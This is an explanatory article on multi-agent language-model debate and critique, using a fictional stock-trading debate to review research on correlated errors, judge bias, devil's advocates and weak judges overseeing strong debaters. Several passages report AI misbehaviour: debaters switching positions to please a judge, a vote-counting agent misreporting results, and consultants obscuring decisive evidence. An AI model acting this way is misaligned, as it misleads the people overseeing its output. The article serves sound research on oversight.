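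Error correlation reflects how often two agents fail on the same questions, whatever answers they give. Kim and colleagues instead count how many of these shared failures involve the same wrong answer. Shared failures do the most damage in a vote when the answers are identical, because the votes for that wrong answer add up.

Related models matched more often. On the Hugging Face questions, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture (the design of the underlying network). Accurate models also matched more often, even when they were unrelated. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by about 5 points on the Hugging Face questions and 13.5 points on Helm, where sharing a company added only 2.2. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the link with accuracy,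 because two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake when the key is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that covers every question. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

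Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% and they would pick the same wrong option on about 1%, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, the score is 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. The full version, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

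Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the trend isn't mainly due to capable models failing on the same few hard questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same accuracies would have reached about 94%, and differences in difficulty between questions explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. An answer counted as correct if most of 100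 people had chosen it, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" are defensible readings.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel still beat each of its members. High correlation between judges limits the benefit of combining them but doesn't always eliminate it.

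### Why errors coincide, and what to do about it

Errors coincide for three main reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The examples use Halden, the fictional pump maker.

| Why the errors coincide | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have the same weights | The bull and the bear misread the same line of the accounts | Run one of them on another model |
| Models from different companies had similar training | Both companies' models have the same mistaken view of what pump makers are worth | Add a check that doesn't rely on a language model's judgment, such as a calculation or a human specialist |
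| The agents read the same evidence | No report mentions that the utility can cancel its contract | Give one agent other documents, or let it search for them |

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much changing the weights helps. They simulated a prediction market, in which traders buy shares in possible outcomes and the price serves as the group's forecast. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on which of two answers was right for questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% one copy achieved alone, and markets of up to 40 copies did no better either.

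Begin and colleagues then compared four small models from different companies. The correlation averaged 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different ones. The judges in *SynthAVE* showed a similar drop, from 0.53 within a model family to 0.34 across families. If two critics each miss 40 of 100 flaws, the second finds about 8 of the first one's misses at a correlation of 0.68 and about 14 at 0.40, compared with 24 if the two are independent. Changing the model is worth doing, but on these figures more than half of the loss remains. (Questions about misconceptions may produce unusually high correlations, and nobody in these studies measured the correlation for finding flaws in an investment case.)

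Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation between copies to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of responses and train it towards the preferred one. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so few developers would want to skip the step. Because the comparison covers only copies of one model, it doesn't establish that preference training makes different companies' models alike, although that would be a natural explanation for any similarity between them.

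Using a different kind of model may not avoid errors that come from similar training. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They collected the wrong verdicts in which one of these models, Jev, was most confident. Judges based on recent GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. The same companies' more expensive models also repeated the errors.

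Some of that overlap may come from the evidence. On most of the scales with several levels, Jev and the language models gave lower marks than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Changing the model would not supply any missing conventions. Agents could be given separate evidence, but they would then have to share it with each other, and the five copies of Llama that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this way rarely did.

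### Debates between different models

In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang and colleagues argue that models with different training can make up for each other's weaknesses. Their method keeps the prompts of any existing debate but picks a model at random from a pool for each reply, so a single debater may use several models in one debate.

The largest test of mixing models, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), had less encouraging results. It used 80 teams of three different open models. After three rounds of debate, a team's final vote was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models. The gap was small but reliable, and it reappeared with a second set of questions. Teams with four different models and five agents did about as well as a vote.

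The mixed teams did gain from discussion. When most of a team began with a wrong answer, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams. Some of that advantage may come from teams whose strongest model was in the minority. But a vote over more answers from the same models corrected at least as many mistakes, and giving the more accurate models extra weight increased the vote's lead. The members' ability mattered far more than their variety. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7%, and teams of three weak ones scored 75.6%.

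Other experiments had similar results. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed debates between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly scored between the worst and the best same-model debates, and occasionally beat the best. Mixing is therefore a reasonable hedge when a developer doesn't know which model is best for the task, but a developer who does know will usually get better results from a debate between copies of that model.

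In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave three small models the reference answer and had them debate whether a student's solution was right. The best mixed panel scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member working alone. The same-model debates lost less, 0.77 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.69 with Phi-4-mini. Weaker members may account for some of the mixed panel's larger loss. The models also had little to argue about, since they only had to compare the solution with the reference. The researchers limit their conclusion to right-or-wrong verdicts and the debate procedure they used.

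Mixing models helped most clearly when a panel had an unreliable member. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), panels from a single model family included one malicious agent, and replacing an honest agent with an honest model from another family improved the panel in every setting. A bull-versus-bear debate is loosely similar because one side always argues for the worse conclusion, but there the manager knows that both sides have instructions.

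Different models can also become more alike during a debate. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents from five model families debated creative work. Compared with voting, debate raised quality scores by about 5 to 6 points out of 100, but the results varied less from one session to the next.

### Why a weaker debater can mislead a stronger one

Wynn and Satija (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often gave up correct answers after reading a peer's reasoning and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them.

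Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the stronger model is right on 90 of 100 questions and the weaker one on 70. If their errors were independent, the weaker model would be right on 7 of the 10 questions the stronger one got wrong, and wrong on 27 of the 90 it got right. The stronger model would have to accept good corrections almost four times as readily as bad ones just to stay at 90. Shared errors make the ratio worse. If the weaker model also fails on 8 of those 10 questions, it can offer only 2 good corrections and 22 bad ones. When two models are equally accurate, each can offer the other as many good corrections as bad ones.

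Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured how readily models accept bad corrections. They gave seven models exam questions. After each correct answer, they showed the model an argument for a wrong option and asked again. Other models, or the same model in an earlier session, wrote these arguments after being told to defend the wrong option, much like a debater on the wrong side. Qwen3.5-35B gave up its correct answer 17.5% of the time, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. All seven ran without extended reasoning, and using it might have made them harder to mislead.

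Whether the argument came from the same model made little difference on average. With ten-sentence arguments, models gave up the right answer 50.2% of the time when the argument was their own and 48.6% when it came from another model. But GPT-5.1 gave in to other models' arguments 5.8 percentage points less often than to its own, while Llama-3.3-70B gave in to them 4.0 points more often. Which model read the argument explained 77% of the variation in these rates, and which model wrote it explained only 12%. A developer who wants to protect a verdict from bad arguments should therefore worry more about which model judges the debate than about which model writes the arguments. The experiment didn't test whether the models that gave in less often would also accept a good correction when they were wrong.

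For each question, the researchers identified the wrong argument that had persuaded the most models. GPT-5.1 had written 24.4% of these arguments and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.7%, so the weaker models were not more persuasive. Weaker debaters therefore do harm mainly by being wrong more often. When debaters are assigned sides, a strong model arguing for the wrong answer is more persuasive than a weaker one would be.

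The success rate of wrong arguments also varied by subject. Across the seven models, it was about 21% in elementary mathematics, 59% in econometrics and 81% on moral disputes. A manager may therefore be easier to mislead about what Halden is worth than about how fast its revenue grew.

### Cheaper ways to vary one model

Running a second company's model adds cost and complexity, so developers often try to get different answers from the model they already have. The simplest way is to raise the temperature, which makes the model choose less probable words more often. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy barely changed. At 1.5 the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy had fallen from 71% to 62%, and random mistakes lower a correlation without adding knowledge the group could use.

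They also tried varying the agents within a market of ten copies.

| Agents in the market | Error correlation | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings for all | 0.60 | 70.4% |
| A different temperature for each | 0.45 | 66.0% |
| A different role for each, such as sceptic or domain expert | 0.44 | 73.2% |

Assigning roles lowered the correlation almost as much as adding a second model did. The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, so the experiment does not show that a less correlated market forecasts better.

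Ferreira and colleagues found no benefit from varying the temperature or from giving agents personas. When answers were sampled separately and put to a vote, varying the temperature changed accuracy by less than half a point. The personas, which were eccentric and included a Zen master who speaks in riddles, made debates worse. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on grade-school maths and 7.3 on commonsense questions, compared with a debate without personas. More varied personas did slightly less harm, but they did not make the agents' first answers differ more often. The loss was smaller for more capable models.

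The two experiments' results may differ because a sceptic's role specifies how a model should treat evidence, while a Zen master's role mostly changes how it talks. The bull's and the bear's instructions are closer to the sceptic's. Prompts may also have less effect on stronger models. Laddha and colleagues gave their judges six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one. The lenient one lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10 points, but Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a point across all six.

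Developers who can access a model's internal activity have another option. Kim and Torr found a direction in this activity that separates prompts slanted one way from prompts slanted the other, and made seven variants of the model by shifting the activity along it by different amounts. In a test with Llama, at least one variant was right on about 70% of questions, compared with roughly 35% for the unaltered model. The variant that was right changed from question to question, and a majority vote among the variants did poorly, so their method weights each variant according to the slant of the prompt.

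Ordinary same-model debate made slanted prompts more harmful on TruthfulQA. Kim and Torr measured the share of questions that a model got right under a neutral wording and two slanted ones. For Mistral, that share fell from 30% without debate to 12% with it, while steering without debate raised it to 59%. They measured accuracy, not the correlation between the variants' errors, so their results can't be compared with the figures for temperature and roles.

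### When the judge shares the debaters' model

A judge that shares a debater's mistakes will accept them as correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was strongest for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, since a right answer was marked wrong if the judge had missed the question.

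Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The pattern extended to similar models from other companies, so choosing a judge from a third company reduces the problem but may not remove it.

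When the bull, the bear and the manager all use the same model, the manager's preference for its own model's output favors neither side. The danger is a mistake that all three share, such as a faulty way of valuing Halden.

Using different models for the debaters creates a new problem if the manager judging the debate is a copy of one of them, because it may favour that side for reasons unrelated to the stock. A developer can check for this by running the debate twice, with the models swapping the bull and bear roles for the second run. If the manager sides with the same model both times, it is biased.

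Labeling an argument as the model's own can add to the effect. When Nikeghbal and colleagues told a model that it had written the opposing argument in an earlier session, it gave up the right answer 7.1 points more often on average, and 18.7 points more often in one case. Some trading systems give the manager lessons from its own earlier decisions. If one of those lessons is wrong, labeling it as the manager's own may make the manager more likely to follow it.

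## Experiments on whether an assigned opponent finds real flaws

The bear's prompt guarantees an objection to buying Halden, the fictional pump maker, but not a good one. Psychologists studied assigned opponents in human groups long before anyone tried the idea with language models. They generally found that an assigned opponent is better than none, and that someone who really disagrees is better still.

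### Devil's advocates in human groups

In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Researchers now use the term for a group member who is told to criticise whatever the group prefers. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, the critic must also defend an alternative. The bear's role is close to both, since arguing against a purchase also means arguing for the only alternative, not buying.

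Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve group decisions, according to reviews cited in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), including Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis. A later review, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, covers 52 studies published since 1969. Among these, controlled experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) assessed 12 techniques for intelligence analysts and found moderate to strong evidence for three, including devil's advocacy.

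Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that a group with a devil's advocate also has a more structured discussion, which could improve its decisions even if the opposition doesn't help. Tests of peer debate have a similar problem when they let the debaters answer twice and the comparison group only once.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared assigned and sincere dissent in experiments, two of which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much to award an injured person. The researchers had chosen a case in which everyone would favour a low award. Each participant read messages that seemed to come from the other three but were written in advance. In some groups, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one argued for a high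 award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

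Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who followed a script. In one condition the dissenter was sincere. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to oppose her argument, or known to match it. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to propose more and better solutions. The devil's advocate who was known to believe her own argument had no such effect, although she differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to make it.

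These experiments show that listeners make less use of the same objections when they know that the speaker was assigned to raise them. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a role, since there is no point in trying to persuade an actor. A language model acting as manager may not react this way. The arguments were scripted, so the experiments don't test whether an assigned opponent thinks of worse objections. They also counted thoughts and solutions, but a participant who considers both sides of an injury claim may still settle on a bad award.

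Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether 135 groups of three could pick the best of four job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group had to combine these facts to see which candidate was best. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose correctly. Groups that began with different favourites did significantly better, even when none of those favourites was right. They did better still when one member already preferred the best candidate. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intensive.

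That is good evidence that sincere disagreement helps, but some of the benefit may not carry over to trading systems. The bull and the bear read the same four reports, so neither has private facts that a debate could reveal.

Two other experiments combined real disagreement with a devil's advocate. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three, some with a devil's advocate and some without. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey studied groups' tendency to keep putting money into a losing option. This tendency fell in groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate, so the technique may work best where some disagreement already exists.

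### Models that argue against their own view

A language model can consistently favour one answer, even if it may not have beliefs in the way a person does. In a same-model debate, the bull and the bear share this leaning, so one of them has to argue against it. If the model tends to favour buying Halden, for example, the bear does.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether it matters if a debater believes the position it argues. They put 300 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion to four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated these in pairs,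 with three turns each, before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main comparison, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each argued both positions so that neither had the easier one throughout.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. The same was true in consultancy, where a model had no opponent.

Carro and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments a debater had written for its own view with those it had written against that view. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the arguments against the debater's view. It rated them as clearer and more relevant for all four models. They also usually contained more evidence and examples, and attacked the other side more. The models won less often when arguing for positions they did not hold, even though their arguments for those positions looked better.

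The researchers suggest that this may resemble lying in people, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. A more ordinary explanation is that GPT-5-chat rated single arguments for qualities such as clarity, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had to decide which side was right. A clear argument with plenty of examples can still support the side the judge thinks is wrong.

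The judge's opinion may also explain much of the advantage in persuasiveness. On an average question, the judge gave 84.5% of its 24 verdicts in these debates to the same position, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters' beliefs usually matched the judge's, a debater that argued for its own belief would win more often without being any more persuasive. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's opinions probably mattered a lot, but leave measuring them to later work. In a trading system where the manager shares the debaters' model, their beliefs would match even more closely, and the side the model already favours would start with an advantage.

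The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model finds fewer real flaws in a position it agrees with. But it does give a manager a reason not to judge the bear by how well it writes, because a model that would have bought Halden can still produce a fluent case against it, full of examples.

### Adversaries that stop opposing

Some models don't keep opposing the others at all, even when assigned to. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had AI agents draft a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. They ran 40 sessions with six model families, and in each session a single model played every character. Half the sessions included the "Hegemon", an authoritarian character instructed to oppose the rest. The debaters wrote proposals separately, reacted to each other's, made final arguments and then voted on every provision of the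 draft.

In two of the six families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, the Hegemon voted *for* every provision in every session and agreed with the other characters during the debate. Models often give way to group pressure, so Ricaud and Galushko checked for conformity by looking at the Hegemon's initial proposals, made before it had seen anyone else's ideas. In both families, those proposals were already indistinguishable from the cooperative characters'. The role had failed before the debate began, so a longer debate or more stubborn opponents would have made no difference.

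The vote counting could have hidden this. The Secretary, the agent that counted the votes, sometimes reported them wrongly, and where its report had failed, the researchers took the votes from the debate transcripts. A developer who relies on the manager's summary of what the bear argued runs a similar risk.

In other model families, the Hegemon did oppose the other agents, and with Z-AI's model it voted against 94% of provisions. Yet even in these families, the finished constitutions covered much the same themes with the Hegemon as without it. One reason is that the Hegemon had one vote in six and the majority decided. A bear has a better chance of affecting the outcome, because a manager who finds its argument convincing can side with it.

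The failures come from only four Hegemon sessions for Mistral and two for Elephant Alpha, and the Mistral model was small, with 24 billion parameters. An authoritarian role may also be harder for a model to maintain than a bear's, since developers train models to avoid some of what an authoritarian would say. The check still takes little enough effort to be worth using. A developer can have the bear write its case before it reads the bull's, give the same reports to a copy with neutral instructions, and compare the two cases. If they raise the same points with the same emphasis, the bear's prompt isn't adding anything.

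### Real flaws and invented ones

An opponent that does object can still object to the wrong things. Researchers have measured this most directly with critics.

In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, model-written critiques helped people find even flaws that human writers had put into summaries to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own work, although that work was also harder to fault. But the measurements suggested that even large models can detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques.

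In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained language models as critics to find bugs in code written by AI. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human's 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated "flawless". They sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with a critic made this mistake less often and caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone.

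The share of real flaws a critic finds means little without the rate at which it objects to true claims, especially when real flaws are rare. The memos that Luo and colleagues checked contained about 54 claims on average. Suppose one claim in each memo is false, and a critic catches 80% of false claims but also objects to 5% of true ones. Over 100 memos, it would catch 80 false claims and object to 265 true ones, so about three in four of its objections would be mistaken. For half of its objections to be correct, it could object to only about 1.5% of true claims.

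A developer can make a model more critical without retraining it, but the model might then also start rejecting true claims. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered models as Kim and Torr did, by altering their internal activity. They added patterns recorded while models played a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate, then tested the models on philosophical questions where a user had first stated an opinion. Without steering, Qwen 3 32B chose the user's answer 84% of the time and Gemma 2 27B about 60%. All three patterns reduced these rates. The skeptic pattern lowered Gemma's rate by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than a pattern built specifically to reduce agreement.

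Some of the effect on Qwen may not have come from the roles, because random patterns of the same strength also made it agree less. A role's name also didn't reliably predict its effect. Gemma agreed less when steered towards a "contrarian" pattern, while Qwen agreed less when steered away from it.

To test whether steering had made Qwen contrary about facts, Kelkar and colleagues gave it eight true claims and eight false ones. With the skeptic or judge pattern, Qwen gave the correct fact every time, as it had without steering. With the devil's advocate pattern, three of the 16 replies could not be settled. This is mildly reassuring, but eight true claims are too few to detect an error rate that would matter in practice. A critic that wrongly rejected one true claim in ten would still have a 43% chance of getting all eight right, and it would raise about five false objections on a 54-claim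 memo.

### What an objection tells the judge

Nemeth's listeners knew that the devil's advocate would have objected to anything, and a manager knows the same about the bear.

Suppose a system considers 100 recommendations to buy, and 40 of them are bad. A bear that must always object will object to all 100, so when the manager hears it object to buying Halden, the chance that the recommendation is bad is still 40%.

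Now suppose a critic may agree or object, as the one tested by Elasky and colleagues can. It objects to 28 of the 40 bad recommendations and 12 of the 60 good ones. The manager can then learn from its verdict without reading its argument. Of its 40 objections, 28 are right, so an objection raises the chance that the recommendation is bad from 40% to 70%. Of the 60 recommendations it accepts, 12 are bad, so its agreement lowers the chance to 20%.

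In general, an objection multiplies the odds that a recommendation is bad by

*h* / *f*,

where *h* is the chance that the critic objects to a bad recommendation and *f* the chance that it objects to a good one. For the critic this is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, which turns odds of 2 to 3 into 7 to 3. For the bear both chances are 1, so the odds don't change. They barely change either for a critic that objects to almost everything, and a critic that never objects gives the manager nothing to update on. The Hegemon's votes came close to one extreme with Z-AI's model and reached the other with Mistral's.

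The bear's argument can still be worth reading, because an agent that has to object must keep looking after a free critic would have given up, and so may find more of the real flaws. Suppose it finds the decisive flaw in 34 of the 40 bad recommendations, compared with the free critic's 28. In the other 66 cases, it makes the strongest objection it can from a point that doesn't justify rejecting the share. The free critic does this only for the 12 good recommendations it objects to. Suppose also that the manager accepts 90% of the decisive objections, and turns down a recommendation only when it accepts the objection. The number of correct decisions then depends on how often the manager accepts the unsound objections.

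| Correct decisions out of 100 | Manager accepts 30% of unsound objections | Manager accepts 5% of unsound objections |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, every recommendation accepted | 60 | 60 |
| Bear that must object | 74 | 88 |
| Critic that may agree | 82 | 85 |

With these numbers, the bear does better only if the manager accepts fewer than about 13% of the unsound objections. A rate that low may be realistic for objections about Halden's acquired revenue, which the manager can look up, but it is much less realistic for objections about whether the shares are too expensive. A developer could therefore use an agent that must object for points the manager can check in the reports, and an agent that may agree for other points.

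A model that is free to agree may still not give its honest opinion. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the models could sometimes choose which position to defend. When the researchers described the judge as likely to hold the opposite view, all four models often switched to the judge's side. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, switched more readily when they had no opponent. Without that description of the judge, the models rarely switched. A critic that knows the manager likes Halden may therefore agree for that reason alone, so its agreement will be more informative if its prompt doesn't reveal what the manager thinks.

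## Experiments in which a weaker judge decides between debaters

A bear improves decisions only if the manager can tell its sound objections from its unsound ones. Researchers who study debate as a method of oversight measure this by giving a judge, either a person or a weaker model, questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right after reading a debate. Debate has often helped judges who could not see the evidence themselves. It has helped only some judges who could see it, and two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest why.

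### Debates about a story

An early series of experiments used human writers in place of AI debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for one of two answers to questions about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Half the arguments supported the wrong answer, and each argument came with one to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the answers, and could also look through the story in that time.

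The workers did best with the story and the quotations but no arguments, and worst with the story alone. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

Neither argument responded to the other, which might have been the problem. In the same group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), professional writers therefore added counter-arguments. The 16 judges, who had done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the opposing arguments, and 72.2% once they had also read the counter-arguments. The drop could easily be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

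All these judges could search the story for the answer, but the judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) could not. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team, read the whole text and could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn, marked as genuine for the judge. The judge decided when to stop and incurred a small penalty for each extra round. In consultancy, one person had twice as much space per turn to defend an answer that was wrong half the time.

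Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent is most useful in these cases because it will quote the decisive passage. A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave that passage out, and a judge without the story cannot otherwise find it.

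The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text from the judge and had more success with language models as debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates helped both people and weaker models, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the text. Some of the advantage therefore comes from finding evidence and not from better reasoning about it.

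*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, where the judge usually saw everything the debaters saw. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there. Carro and colleagues add that in these conditions debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

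### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates debate's successes from its failures when the judge sees the problem and the whole solution. In their experiments, published in May 2026, a proposer solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

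Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could be right most of the time by accepting everything. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers measured macro-F1. For each kind of solution, correct and wrong, the F1 score is

2*h* / (2*h* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of that kind that the judge classifies correctly and *m* is the total number of its mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is right 75% of the time, but it scores 0.86 on the correct solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. A judge that rejects 15 of the 25 wrong solutions and 5 of the 75 correct ones is right 85% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

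The table shows the five pairings of debaters and judge. "Judge alone" means a judge that saw the solution without debate or advocacy. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Critic wrong | Judge alone wrong | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking |
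|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 11% | 22% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 9% | 24% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 22% | 37% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 20% | 17% | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 24% | 25% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

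Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge alone. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and any benefit was too small to detect. The first result depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's lead over it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

The extra computation does not explain the gain, at least for code. Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge a second consultant that defended a separate solution, and macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points, an inconclusive difference.

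For debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at checking answers, not just better at checking answers than at producing them. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems by themselves, but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked a finished solution. This gap appeared in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed. It did not predict whether debate would work because the judge also checks solutions better than it produces them. The gpt-oss-20B judge could solve only 59% of the programming problems, but it correctly assessed 83% of the solutions it checked.

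The judge must also test what the critic tells it. One programming task was to build a tree of *n* connected points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposed program rejected only totals below 3. Working alone, the Qwen3.5-35B judge checked the examples in the question and one trivial case, then approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a test, found the fault and rejected the program.

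The gpt-oss-20B judge, however, rejected another correct objection. The critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table that listed a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges accept fewer wrong solutions. With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, these mistakes fell from 16.0% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.7% in debate, while wrongly rejected solutions stayed at about 3.5%. Some critics were much more reliable than others. The Gemini critic was right about 35 of the 36 puzzle solutions it disagreed with, while about a third of the Qwen3.5-35B critic's objections were wrong. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the task matters, because an invented flaw in a puzzle solution is easy to disprove from the examples, but a critic can misdescribe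 a program's steps and still sound convincing to a judge that isn't running it.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The same two pairings had neither a better critic nor a judge that checks, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more. The pairings that succeeded also used the more capable models. Another model estimated the checking rates from the transcripts, and no person had verified its estimates.

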